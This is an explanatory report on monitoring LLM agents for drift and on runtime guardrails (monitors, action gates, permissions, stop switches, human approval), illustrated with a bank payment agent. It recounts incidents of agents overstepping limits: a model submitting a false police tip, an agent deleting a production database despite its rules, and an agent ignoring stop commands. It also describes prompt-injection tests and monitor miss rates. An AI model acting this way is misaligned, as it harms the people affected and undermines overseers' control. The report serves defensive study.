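The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap considerably, so the cost saving is better supported than the difference in scores. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

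*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next tokens. At a low temperature, a tiny change inside the model can then visibly change its text. The ratio between the two tokens' probabilities is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between the model's internal scores for them and T is the temperature. In an exact tie, d is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. If an update moves d to 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25 to 49.75, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e^10, about 22,000 to 1, and the model gives practically the same answer every time.

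The method finds such prompts by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tried. On the same kind of altered models, the method was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text. The team also ran it on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers.

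A dishonest provider could learn to recognise test prompts and send only those to the proper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that avoids recognisable query patterns and compares the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model on the customer's computers. The check works only if the customer can get a copy, which rules out most leading commercial models.

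All these methods detect change, but not whether the change made the system worse. New chips in a data centre may set off an alarm, so a bank should treat one as a reason to retest. The methods can also miss faults that come and go. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, ten test requests would all have reached the right servers about 92% of the time. The methods also don't test the harness, because the prompts go straight to the model. Even hourly prompts to the API would have missed all three edits that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

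To catch that kind of drift, the bank has to run fixed tasks through a copy of the whole system that has the agent's current memory but cannot move money. Suppose it uses 200 old invoices that each require a call to the supplier. If the agent's call rate falls from 99% to 90%, missed calls rise from about 2 to about 20, which is obvious after one run. An increase in errors from 2% to 4% means 8 wrong invoices instead of 4, which could be chance, so detecting smaller changes requires a larger set. The set also becomes outdated, because last year's invoices will not include this year's new customers. Rao and colleagues mention that some models can apparently detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

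### Tool-use patterns and model graders

The agent's log of tool calls shows its behaviour on real work, without labels or a test set. The stability index can be applied to this log too. When the fraud-checking agent's update cut the payment agent's telephone calls from 97% of invoices to 46%, an index with two groups, invoices with a call and invoices without one, would have reached about 1.9. Rath's stability index includes measures of this kind. However, this approach misses payments to the wrong account, because they use the same tools in the same order as payments to the right one.

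Another language model can read each case and judge whether the agent acted correctly. Such graders are fast and cheap enough to cover every payment, but they make mistakes of their own. If r is the agent's true error rate, s is the share of real errors that the grader catches and f is the share of correct payments that it wrongly flags, then

share of payments flagged = s · r + f · (1 − r)

If a grader flags 80% of errors (s) and wrongly flags 5% of everything else (f), it flags 6.5% of payments when the true error rate is 2% and 8.0% when the true rate is 4%. Because false flags hide much of the doubling, a cumulative sum test set for this change needs about 5,300 graded payments, compared with 1,160 if the grading were perfect. The imperfect grader can still catch drift sooner if it checks many more payments. Reading all 500 payments a day, it needs 11 days, while staff who check 25 a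 day perfectly need 46.

The bigger danger is that the grader drifts. If an update raises its false-flag rate from 5% to 6.5%, the share of payments flagged goes from 6.5% to 8.0% even though the agent has not changed. The bank would see the same rise if the agent's errors had doubled. It can tell the two causes apart by keeping a few hundred payments that staff have already judged and running the grader on them after every alarm.

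False alarms also limit how far back anyone can search. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its internal evaluations in 2026, looking for models that had got out of their test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on one such search, which found test runs that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those 481 million transcripts, it would produce 481,000 false alarms for people to read.

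### What practitioners told NIST

Much of this is familiar to people who run AI systems, to judge by the NIST report from Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the literature in the same way. Three language models also suggested categories for an early draft. The final version has six:

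| Category | What it asks | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of payments that are wrong |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Errors on one group of servers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Staff who approve payments without reading |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | A forged invoice with hidden instructions |
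| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Payments to newly sanctioned firms |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Small suppliers who wait longer for their money |

The report classifies drift under functionality, but drift can easily have a different kind of cause. For example, Anthropic's routing bug was an operational fault that customers experienced as a worse model.

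The participants mostly had questions about drift. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when repairs quickly follow alarms. This is hard to answer because if the bank adjusts the agent after each alarm, its records mix drift with repairs, and last quarter's figures no longer describe the system now running. Participants also wanted agreed thresholds for how far a system may move from its baseline before somebody has to act.

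They complained of a lack of good "ground truth", data with answers known to be correct. Labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to one of the reviewed papers. The delays in the table above are therefore somewhat optimistic for a system such as one that summarises patients' records, where a missing line may never be noticed.

The third complaint was that logs are scattered across systems. To reconstruct one bad payment, the bank might need the harness's log, the model vendor's records, the telephone system's call list and whatever the supplier's invoicing agent kept. According to another paper in the review, delays between machines make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Privacy rules and contracts can also stop companies from sharing their logs.

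AI 800-4 collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is or test any remedy. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the agents and incidents described here.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that addresses the problem of scattered logs within a single system. It runs an agent over weeks and writes every model call, tool call and safety decision to files that it only adds to. Each entry links to the step that caused it and records which model ran, so an operator can trace a stored fact or an email back to its origin. Brady ran one copy for one operator over 23 days and calls the evidence anecdotal. The record would not cover a vendor's servers or a supplier's agent, and someone still has to read it.

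### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled it in as a possible witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

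Anthropic found out on September 28 that one of its models had submitted a false tip to the police 72 days earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on October 9. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, then found it in the tip site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They called the delay "unacceptable".

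Nothing suggests that Haiku 4.5 had changed by July, so this fault was probably present from the start and not a result of drift. It is still a useful example of late detection because every kind of monitoring described above would have struggled to catch it. The input was an ordinary web page in a test that used random web pages, and the outcome left its trace in someone else's spam folder. A cumulative sum test looks for a change in a rate, so one false tip among thousands of harmless tasks would barely affect the result.

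The behaviour was the only thing Anthropic could have seen in time, presumably in its own transcripts. A simple search for submitted forms would have found the false homicide tip that evening, but somebody had to think of forms as a risk first. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A monitor built from the same list would not have checked for form submissions either.

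Anthropic says the harm was small in all the cases in its report. In this case, that was largely because of the police site's spam filter. If a bank's agent sent a payment to the wrong account, no such filter would catch it at the receiving end, and after 72 days the money would be gone. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

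## The main kinds of runtime guardrail and how they work

The detection methods above can take days or weeks to reveal a change, but a wrong payment can leave the bank within seconds. Runtime guardrails work fast enough to stop such a payment, whether the agent has drifted, had the fault from the start or acted on a forged invoice.

Guardrails differ in what they judge, which may be a piece of text, a single action or a whole course of actions. They also differ in how they decide. Some use a model trained on examples, and others use fixed rules that somebody wrote. A bank could use all of these:

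| What the guardrail judges | With a learned model | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A classifier scans incoming emails for hidden instructions | Software blocks any outgoing email that contains a card number |
| A single action | A second language model checks whether a payment matches the customer's request | Software refuses to pay a new account unless the telephone log shows a call to the supplier |
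| A course of actions | A monitor estimates the risk that the agent's steps so far will lead to a data leak | Software stops all payments once the day's total reaches £300,000 |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. A learned guardrail can handle other cases, but its error rates, like the agent's, can change when the inputs change or its vendor updates it.

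### Filters on text

A text filter labels text as safe or unsafe. The harness sends it each incoming message before the message reaches the model, or each answer before the answer reaches the user, and blocks anything the filter labels unsafe. Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta, is a language model trained to recognise categories of harmful content.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, tested Llama Guard 4 on records of agent runs from four benchmarks. It caught between 16% and 67% of the harmful runs, and each check took 0.13 to 0.45 seconds. On three of the benchmarks it flagged at most 6% of harmless runs. On the fourth, where harm builds up over several ordinary steps, it flagged 78% of the harmless runs and only 41% of the harmful ones. Lin and colleagues were comparing Llama Guard 4 with their own guardrail. They also had to adapt Llama Guard 4 to a task it wasn't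 designed for, so these results don't show how well it filters a chatbot's answers.

The main weakness of a filter that receives only the text is that it cannot check facts outside the text, and better training would not fix this. Suppose the payment agent is about to send the instruction "Pay £8,400 to Harlow Joinery, account ending 3312". The payment is right if the joiners did the work, own that account and have not already been paid. If any of these is false, the payment is wrong, but the text is the same, so the filter has to give it the same label.

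Chu argues more generally that filtering inputs and outputs can be enough for a model that takes one input and gives one output, but an agent can do harm through a combination of actions, each of which it is allowed to take. Chu's survey also sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and the time an attack takes to unfold. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, so a filter's good score is little evidence that it stops memory poisoning that takes effect weeks later. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

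Text filters are still useful for problems that show in the text, such as a card number in an outgoing email or a hidden instruction to the agent in an invoice.

### Learned checks on single actions

To judge whether an action fits its purpose, a guardrail needs some record of the purpose. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a second model to compare the agent's proposed actions with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

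1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse.
2. Every other action goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking.
3. If the fast filter flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
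4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns control to the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the checker to approve a bad action, and the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text. Without those results, if the agent cancels job abc123, the checker cannot determine whether the job ID came from a search or the agent made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. The checker then missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

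The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the full procedure wrongly flagged 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the fast filter missed 6.6% and the full procedure missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

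This kind of check may work less well for the payment agent, because no user types a request for each invoice. The checker would have to rely on the bank's standing instructions and on the invoice, which a fraudster may have written. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates a task to another, because the first agent's instruction replaces the user's request and can make an unauthorised task look authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when an agent delegates a task.

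Outside firms have tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and that the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in content the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without such a check, so this test could hardly show what the check contributes. The effect was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which a comparable review mode in Codex cut successful attacks from 19% to 6%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

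### Monitors that predict where a task is heading

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Reading a customer's file is normal for the payment agent, and so is sending an email, but emailing the file's contents to an outsider is a data leak. A predictive monitor follows the whole task and raises an alarm when the steps so far make harm likely.

A simple version uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the payment agent starts each task at low risk, becomes "exposed" when it opens confidential customer records, and commits a violation if it sends them outside the bank. At each step the chances are:

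| Current state | Stay | Become exposed | Violate | Finish safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exposed | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Let v_E be the chance that an exposed agent eventually commits a violation, and v_L the same chance from low risk. An exposed agent either violates now, with probability 0.2, or stays exposed, with probability 0.6, and faces the same chance again. So

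v_E = 0.2 + 0.6 · v_E, which gives v_E = 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%

v_L = 0.7 · v_L + 0.1 · v_E, which gives v_L = 0.05 / 0.3 ≈ 17%

If the monitor stops every task that becomes exposed, it will stop 200 of the 600 tasks. Of these, 100 would have ended in a violation and 100 would have finished safely. The monitor catches every violation, but it also stops 20% of the 500 harmless tasks. The alarm comes 2.5 steps before the violation on average, because an exposed agent has a 40% chance of leaving that state at each step.

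Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor of this kind in *SAFETYDRIFT* (2026). They use "safety drift" to mean a build-up of risk within one task, which can happen even if the system never changes. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. They used 285 simulated runs of a Claude Sonnet agent to estimate the chances of moving between levels in each of four task categories, then tested the monitor on 72 more runs.

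The monitor detected 94.7% of the violations (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the harmless runs (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the harmless runs. Giving it the three most recent actions as context raised detection only to 57.9%, and increased false alarms to 47.1%. The monitor takes under a thousandth of a millisecond per step because it only looks up a number in a table, while the language model took more than half a second.

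The paper's claim that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised follows from its Markov chain having no "finish" state. If the tasks in the example above stayed in their current state instead of finishing, the chance of an eventual violation would be 100% from both states. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, so their monitor uses the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

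The detection rate is also weak evidence that tracking an agent's steps helps, because the type of task alone predicted most violations. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 runs that involved handling data, but only six of the 157 runs of system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication or data task before it started, and nothing else, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). It would have done about as well as the monitor without observing the agent.

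Some of the violations may not have been harmful either. The rules treat any irreversible use of the network after reading sensitive data as a violation, regardless of what the agent sent. An agent that removed customers' names from a summary before emailing it would still break them.

DreamGuard replaces the hand-written risk levels with a learned summary of the task so far. A small neural network stores this summary as a fixed-size set of numbers and updates it at each step. Before the agent acts, the network predicts how the proposed action would change those numbers. It then computes one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up. A high danger score blocks the action, and a high combined score holds it.

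Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs that were known to be safe. For the hold, they found the highest combined score in each safe run and chose a threshold that only a small share of these would reach. They trained and calibrated the monitor on the SafetyDrift data alone, then applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
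| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo (instructions hidden in tool results) | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench (direct and indirect attacks) | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security (leaks, stolen credentials and similar) | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On AgentDojo, DreamGuard's false alarm rate was eight times its rate on familiar data. A bank can expect a similar increase if it calibrates a monitor on this year's invoices and next year's are different. A rival monitor trained on the same data did far worse than DreamGuard, catching 96% of harmful runs on SafetyDrift but only 16% on Agent Security Bench. DreamGuard also lost most of its early warning, intervening before the first harmful action in 96% of harmful runs on SafetyDrift but only 35% on ASSE-Security. An alarm at the harmful action itself still comes in time to block it.

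DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 19 seconds for two guardrails that use a language model to reason about the action. If the payment agent takes a dozen actions on an awkward invoice, DreamGuard adds 0.3 seconds and the slower guardrails add at least a minute. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

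Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on how well today's oversight would work as AI becomes more capable, and how oversight could degrade.

### Action gates

An action gate avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't have to interpret the model. It is ordinary software that runs when the agent calls a tool and blocks the call unless fixed conditions hold. Akkil and colleagues used such gates in their simulated town. For instance, the software rejected any vote cast outside the town hall, whatever the agent claimed.

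For a payment to a new account, the bank's gate might require that:

- the telephone system's log shows a completed call to the supplier's number on file since the invoice arrived;
- the supplier is not on today's sanctions list;
- the amount is below £10,000, or a named employee has approved it.

The facts a gate checks must come from a source the agent cannot write to. If the gate accepts the agent's own note that it called the supplier, an agent that has stopped calling but still writes the note will pass the check.

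Unlike constraint pinning, this kind of gate works even if the agent ignores its instructions, so it remains effective during many kinds of behavioural drift. It can also reveal drift quickly. The fraud-checking agent's update cut the payment agent's telephone calls from 97% of invoices to 46%. A gate that required a call for every invoice would have blocked 54% of payments after the update, up from 3% before. Staff would have noticed on the first day, and no payment would have gone out without a call.

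The checks take almost no time, but a blocked payment may wait hours for a person to review it. The more serious weakness is that whoever writes a gate has to foresee each kind of harm. A £10,000 limit does not stop an agent from paying a false £40,000 invoice in five instalments of £8,000, unless the gate adds up payments to the same supplier. If the bank checks payments but not changes to suppliers' stored details, the agent can replace a correct account number with a fraudster's, and the next transfer will pass as a payment to an existing supplier.

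People also write rules that are broader than they look. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, and a Python program can delete files, send data or run almost any other command. Auto mode suspends such rules so that the commands go to the checker.

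### Narrow permissions and the PocketOS deletion

A permission limits what an agent can reach. On a weekend in April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records until PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

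The agent's written instructions should have prevented this. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* quotes the agent's later admission that its rules forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The model produced that explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but the instruction clearly did not stop it. There is also no sign that the agent had drifted, and the same combination of model, credentials and database might have failed on any earlier day.

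Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explains how the deletion happened in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request, which Railway's software carried out immediately.

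Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within a project. The agent's error began in staging, a test copy of the system, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. If the only token on that computer had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the request to delete the production database, regardless of which model the agent used or how its instructions were worded. A token limited to the whole project might not have been enough, since one project can contain both environments.

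The agent found this token by itself, so limits on the credentials PocketOS meant it to use would not have helped. Limits have to cover every credential the agent can read. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process did not make the differences between tokens obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

A delay would also have helped. Railway let users undo deletions made through its website for 48 hours, but not those made through its API, which the agent used. Railway has since added the same 48-hour period to the API. This lengthens the time to harm, which is the time between a wrong action and irreversible damage. A bank can similarly hold first payments to new accounts for a day, but it cannot easily recall money that has already gone.

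Narrow permissions take work to maintain, because someone has to grant each new kind of access a job requires. They also can't block a wrong action without blocking right actions of the same type. The payment agent needs permission to make payments, and that permission also covers payments to fraudsters.

### Spending limits, rate limits and stop switches

The £10,000 hold limits each payment but not the total. At 500 payments a day of £9,999 each, the agent could still send out almost £5 million without approval. A daily cap of £300,000 would limit the damage from any fault in the agent, including one that nobody has imagined. The loss could still grow day by day, so the worst case is

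maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

or £900,000 over three days. The cap should apply to the bank account and not to each agent, since ten agents with a cap of £300,000 each could spend £3 million between them.

The bank has to set the cap above its busiest normal day, or it will block legitimate payments at the end of every month. As business grows, even a cap that once had plenty of room will start to block them. Small errors will never reach the cap, because an agent that pays 4% of invoices wrongly may still spend a normal amount each day. Finding that fault requires the error counts described earlier.

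A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If the payment agent can make at most 60 payments an hour, staff who notice a problem after ten minutes will have about ten payments to trace. But a rate limit does not prevent a single disastrous action, such as the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

A stop switch must cut off the agent's tools rather than rely on telling the model to stop. Summer Yue's email agent reportedly kept going after she had told it several times to stop. Cancelling the agent's access token works even if the model ignores instructions. The switch must also act before the harm is done, so software usually has to trigger it. ICAEW reports that PocketOS's founder was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. Auto mode has an automatic trigger. After three blocks in a row, the software ends the agent's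 process if no user is present to take over.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause new errors. If the payment agent has sent the money but not yet recorded the payment, it may pay the same invoice again after a restart. The bank can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique number and having the payment system reject any second payment with the same number.

### Simplex and the choice of a fallback

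When a guardrail stops an agent, something else has to take over its work. Physical control systems have a well-established method for this, the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified controller is the fallback. A third component monitors the system and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

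Suppose an AI model steers a delivery robot down a hospital corridor at up to v = 2 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, at a = 1 metre per second squared, and the software checks the distance to the nearest fixed obstacle every Δt = 0.1 seconds. It must take over when the distance is no more than

v² / (2a) + v · Δt = 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 metres

The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the robot can travel before the next check. If these numbers are right, the robot will stop in time whatever the AI does, so the guarantee holds even if the hospital replaces the AI model or the model drifts.

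The guarantee depends on the engineers' assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the corridor. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle. Simplex protects against drift in the complex controller, but the engineers still have to check that those assumptions remain true.

The design is harder to apply to an agent that handles invoices or medical notes, for two reasons. The first is that the boundary is hard to define. The robot's distance from a wall can be measured, but nobody has a formula for how close a payment agent is to trusting a forged invoice, or how close a summary of a patient's record is to leaving out an allergy. The bank can set limits on amounts and accounts, but not on the agent's judgement of whether an invoice is genuine.

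The second is the fallback action, which has to be safe by itself. Most invoices can safely wait a day, but a company's payroll can't, and a bank that holds every payment for a week would do serious harm. Stopping an infusion pump can hurt a patient who depends on the drug, just as giving too much can. If an AI system routes calls in a telephone network, switching it off without a replacement could cut off emergency calls. In such cases the fallback has to be another working system, such as fixed routing tables that engineers keep up to date or a fixed infusion rate set by the patient's doctor.

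Staff are a common fallback, but they need the time and skills to take over. If processing an invoice by hand takes ten minutes, 500 invoices a day take about 83 hours, a full day's work for about 11 people. A bank that moved those people to other jobs after deploying the agent no longer has this fallback, even if its plans still list it.

### Human approval

Many organisations rely on a person to approve risky actions. This works only if the person reads each request carefully and knows enough to spot a bad one. An employee who has to approve all 500 of the payment agent's invoices in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 54 seconds for each. If a gate sends the employee only the 15 riskiest, they can spend half an hour on each.

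Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

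The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach that point.

The study probably understates how careful people would be at a bank. The testers worked in a test environment, so a mistake could not damage anything of their own, whereas a bank employee who approves a fraudulent payment may have to explain it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check beats manual approval. Even so, the gap is so large that a bank should not assume its approvers catch most bad payments without testing them.

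Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little in this experiment. The testers refused only six commands that the checker had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. A person helps more when they have information the software lacks, for example when an employee knows the supplier and can phone them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

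The form of the request may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans may be rejected as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a long series of small ones. A bank could ask an employee to approve the afternoon's payments to new suppliers in a single list, with the telephone log and the bank's own account records beside each payment. The agent's explanation should come last or be left out, since it could persuade a person as easily as it could persuade an automatic checker.

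The bank can also use Anthropic's method to measure how attentive its approvers are. It could occasionally add a false invoice to the list, block the payment in software whatever the employee decides, and count how many false invoices employees approve.

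## How much evidence makes a guardrail adequate

The bank plants false invoices to learn what share of bad payments its approvers let through. If the share is 5%, whether that is good enough depends on how many bad payments reach the approvers and how much harm each one does.

A guardrail is adequate if the risk that remains with it in place is below a stated limit for a stated use. Somebody has to choose the limit, and the choice is a judgement about acceptable harm that no test result can settle. The remaining risk depends on five things:

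- the fault rate p, the share of the agent's actions that are harmful;
- the miss rate m, the share of those that the guardrail lets through;
- the harm per miss h;
- the time to harm, which determines how many misses people can still reverse and so affects h;
- the quality of the fallback, measured here as g, the average harm done each time the guardrail stops an action and the fallback takes over.

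If the agent takes N actions a day and the false alarm rate is f, then

daily harm = N · p · m · h + N · [p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f] · g

The first part is the harm from misses. The second is the harm that follows from alarms, whether real or false.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a payment company's agent takes a million actions a day, of which 0.1% are faulty, and its guardrail misses 5% of the faulty actions and stops 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, the guardrail stops 950 of the 1,000 faulty actions and lets 50 through. It also stops 9,990 harmless actions, so only about 9% of the actions it stops are faulty.

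Suppose a missed fault costs £2,000 on average. Staff take over every stopped action and get 0.5% of them wrong at the same cost per error, which adds an average of £10 per alarm. Suppose drift then doubles the fault rate and raises the miss rate to 20%, because the new faults look different from those the guardrail's designers expected.

| | At approval | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
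| Faults that get through | 50 | 400 |
| Alarms per day | 10,940 | 11,580 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 14% |
| Harm from misses | £100,000 | £800,000 |
| Harm from staff errors on stopped actions | £109,400 | £115,800 |
| Total daily harm | £209,400 | £915,800 |

With a limit of £250,000 a day, the guardrail was adequate at approval and is now far from adequate, although nobody has changed it. A manager who watches only the alarms might conclude that the guardrail has improved, because the number of alarms has risen by 6% and a larger share of them are real.

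The company has to measure missed faults to see the problem. Checking a random 1,000 of the allowed actions each day would find about one missed fault every 20 days before the drift and about eight every 20 days after it. Planting 200 faults would reveal the change much faster, because the guardrail would miss about 10 of them before the drift and about 40 after it.

At approval, the staff's errors do slightly more harm than the guardrail's misses. Halving either the false alarm rate or the miss rate would therefore save roughly £50,000 a day. Checking alarms also adds to staff costs, since at one minute each, 10,940 alarms take 182 hours, a full day's work for 24 people. Staff who find nothing wrong in ten alarms out of eleven may also stop reading them carefully.

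An average loss of £2,000 per miss can include rare, very large losses. If one miss in 10,000 costs £10 million, it adds only £1,000 to the average, but at 50 misses a day, a loss of that size happens about every 200 days. The company therefore needs a separate limit on the largest single loss, which ordinary software can enforce.

The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common violations are. When Dhodapkar and Pishori tested SafetyDrift, their predictive monitor, 36 of its 40 alarms were real, but violations were common in the test, occurring in 38 of the 72 runs. Suppose only 1% of a bank's tasks would end in a violation. At the test's detection and false alarm rates, out of 10,000 tasks the monitor would catch about 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 11.8% of the other 9,900, or about 1,168. Only about 7.5% of its alarms would be real. That figure is rough because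 the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends from 5% to 27%, which would put the share of real alarms between 16% and 3%.

The monitor can still be useful. A dozen false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent look for a safer route, but that is far too many if each alarm stops a patient's infusion.

### Time to harm

A guardrail has to detect a wrong action, select a response and carry it out before the damage becomes permanent. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and no human reviewer could have stopped it in that time, but a 48-hour period for undoing such a deletion gives a person a realistic chance to reverse it.

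In the payment example, suppose the company holds outgoing money for a day and staff find and reverse 60% of the misses in that time. The 50 daily misses then cost £40,000, the same as if the miss rate had fallen from 5% to 2%, though the guardrail catches no more faults. After the drift, the hold would save £480,000 a day.

Early warning helps in the same way if it leaves enough time to act. If each of the agent's steps takes five seconds, SafetyDrift's average warning of 3.7 steps amounts to less than 20 seconds. Software can halt the agent in that time, but an employee would barely have time to open the log.

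Time to harm can change after approval. If the company moves to instant payments, a wrong transfer that used to be reversible until the evening becomes final in seconds. The agent and the guardrail haven't changed, but the staff's daily search for misses now happens too late to reverse the transfer.

### Guardrails that fail on the same cases as the agent

The miss rate in the formula is the share of the agent's own faults that the guardrail fails to catch. A test on other faults can give a very different number, particularly if the guardrail runs on a model similar to the agent's.

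Suppose 1% of the million daily actions involve invoices that are confusing because the total is smudged or two companies have nearly the same name. The agent gets 5% of these wrong and 0.05% of the rest, so about half of its 1,000 daily faults are on confusing invoices. The guardrail's model also does worse on these invoices, missing half of the faults on them but only 4.5% of the faults on ordinary ones. If testers plant faults in randomly chosen invoices, 99% of the planted faults will be on ordinary invoices, and the testers will measure a miss rate of about 5%. In use, the miss rate will be about 27%, so some 270 faults a day will get through instead of the 50 expected from the test.

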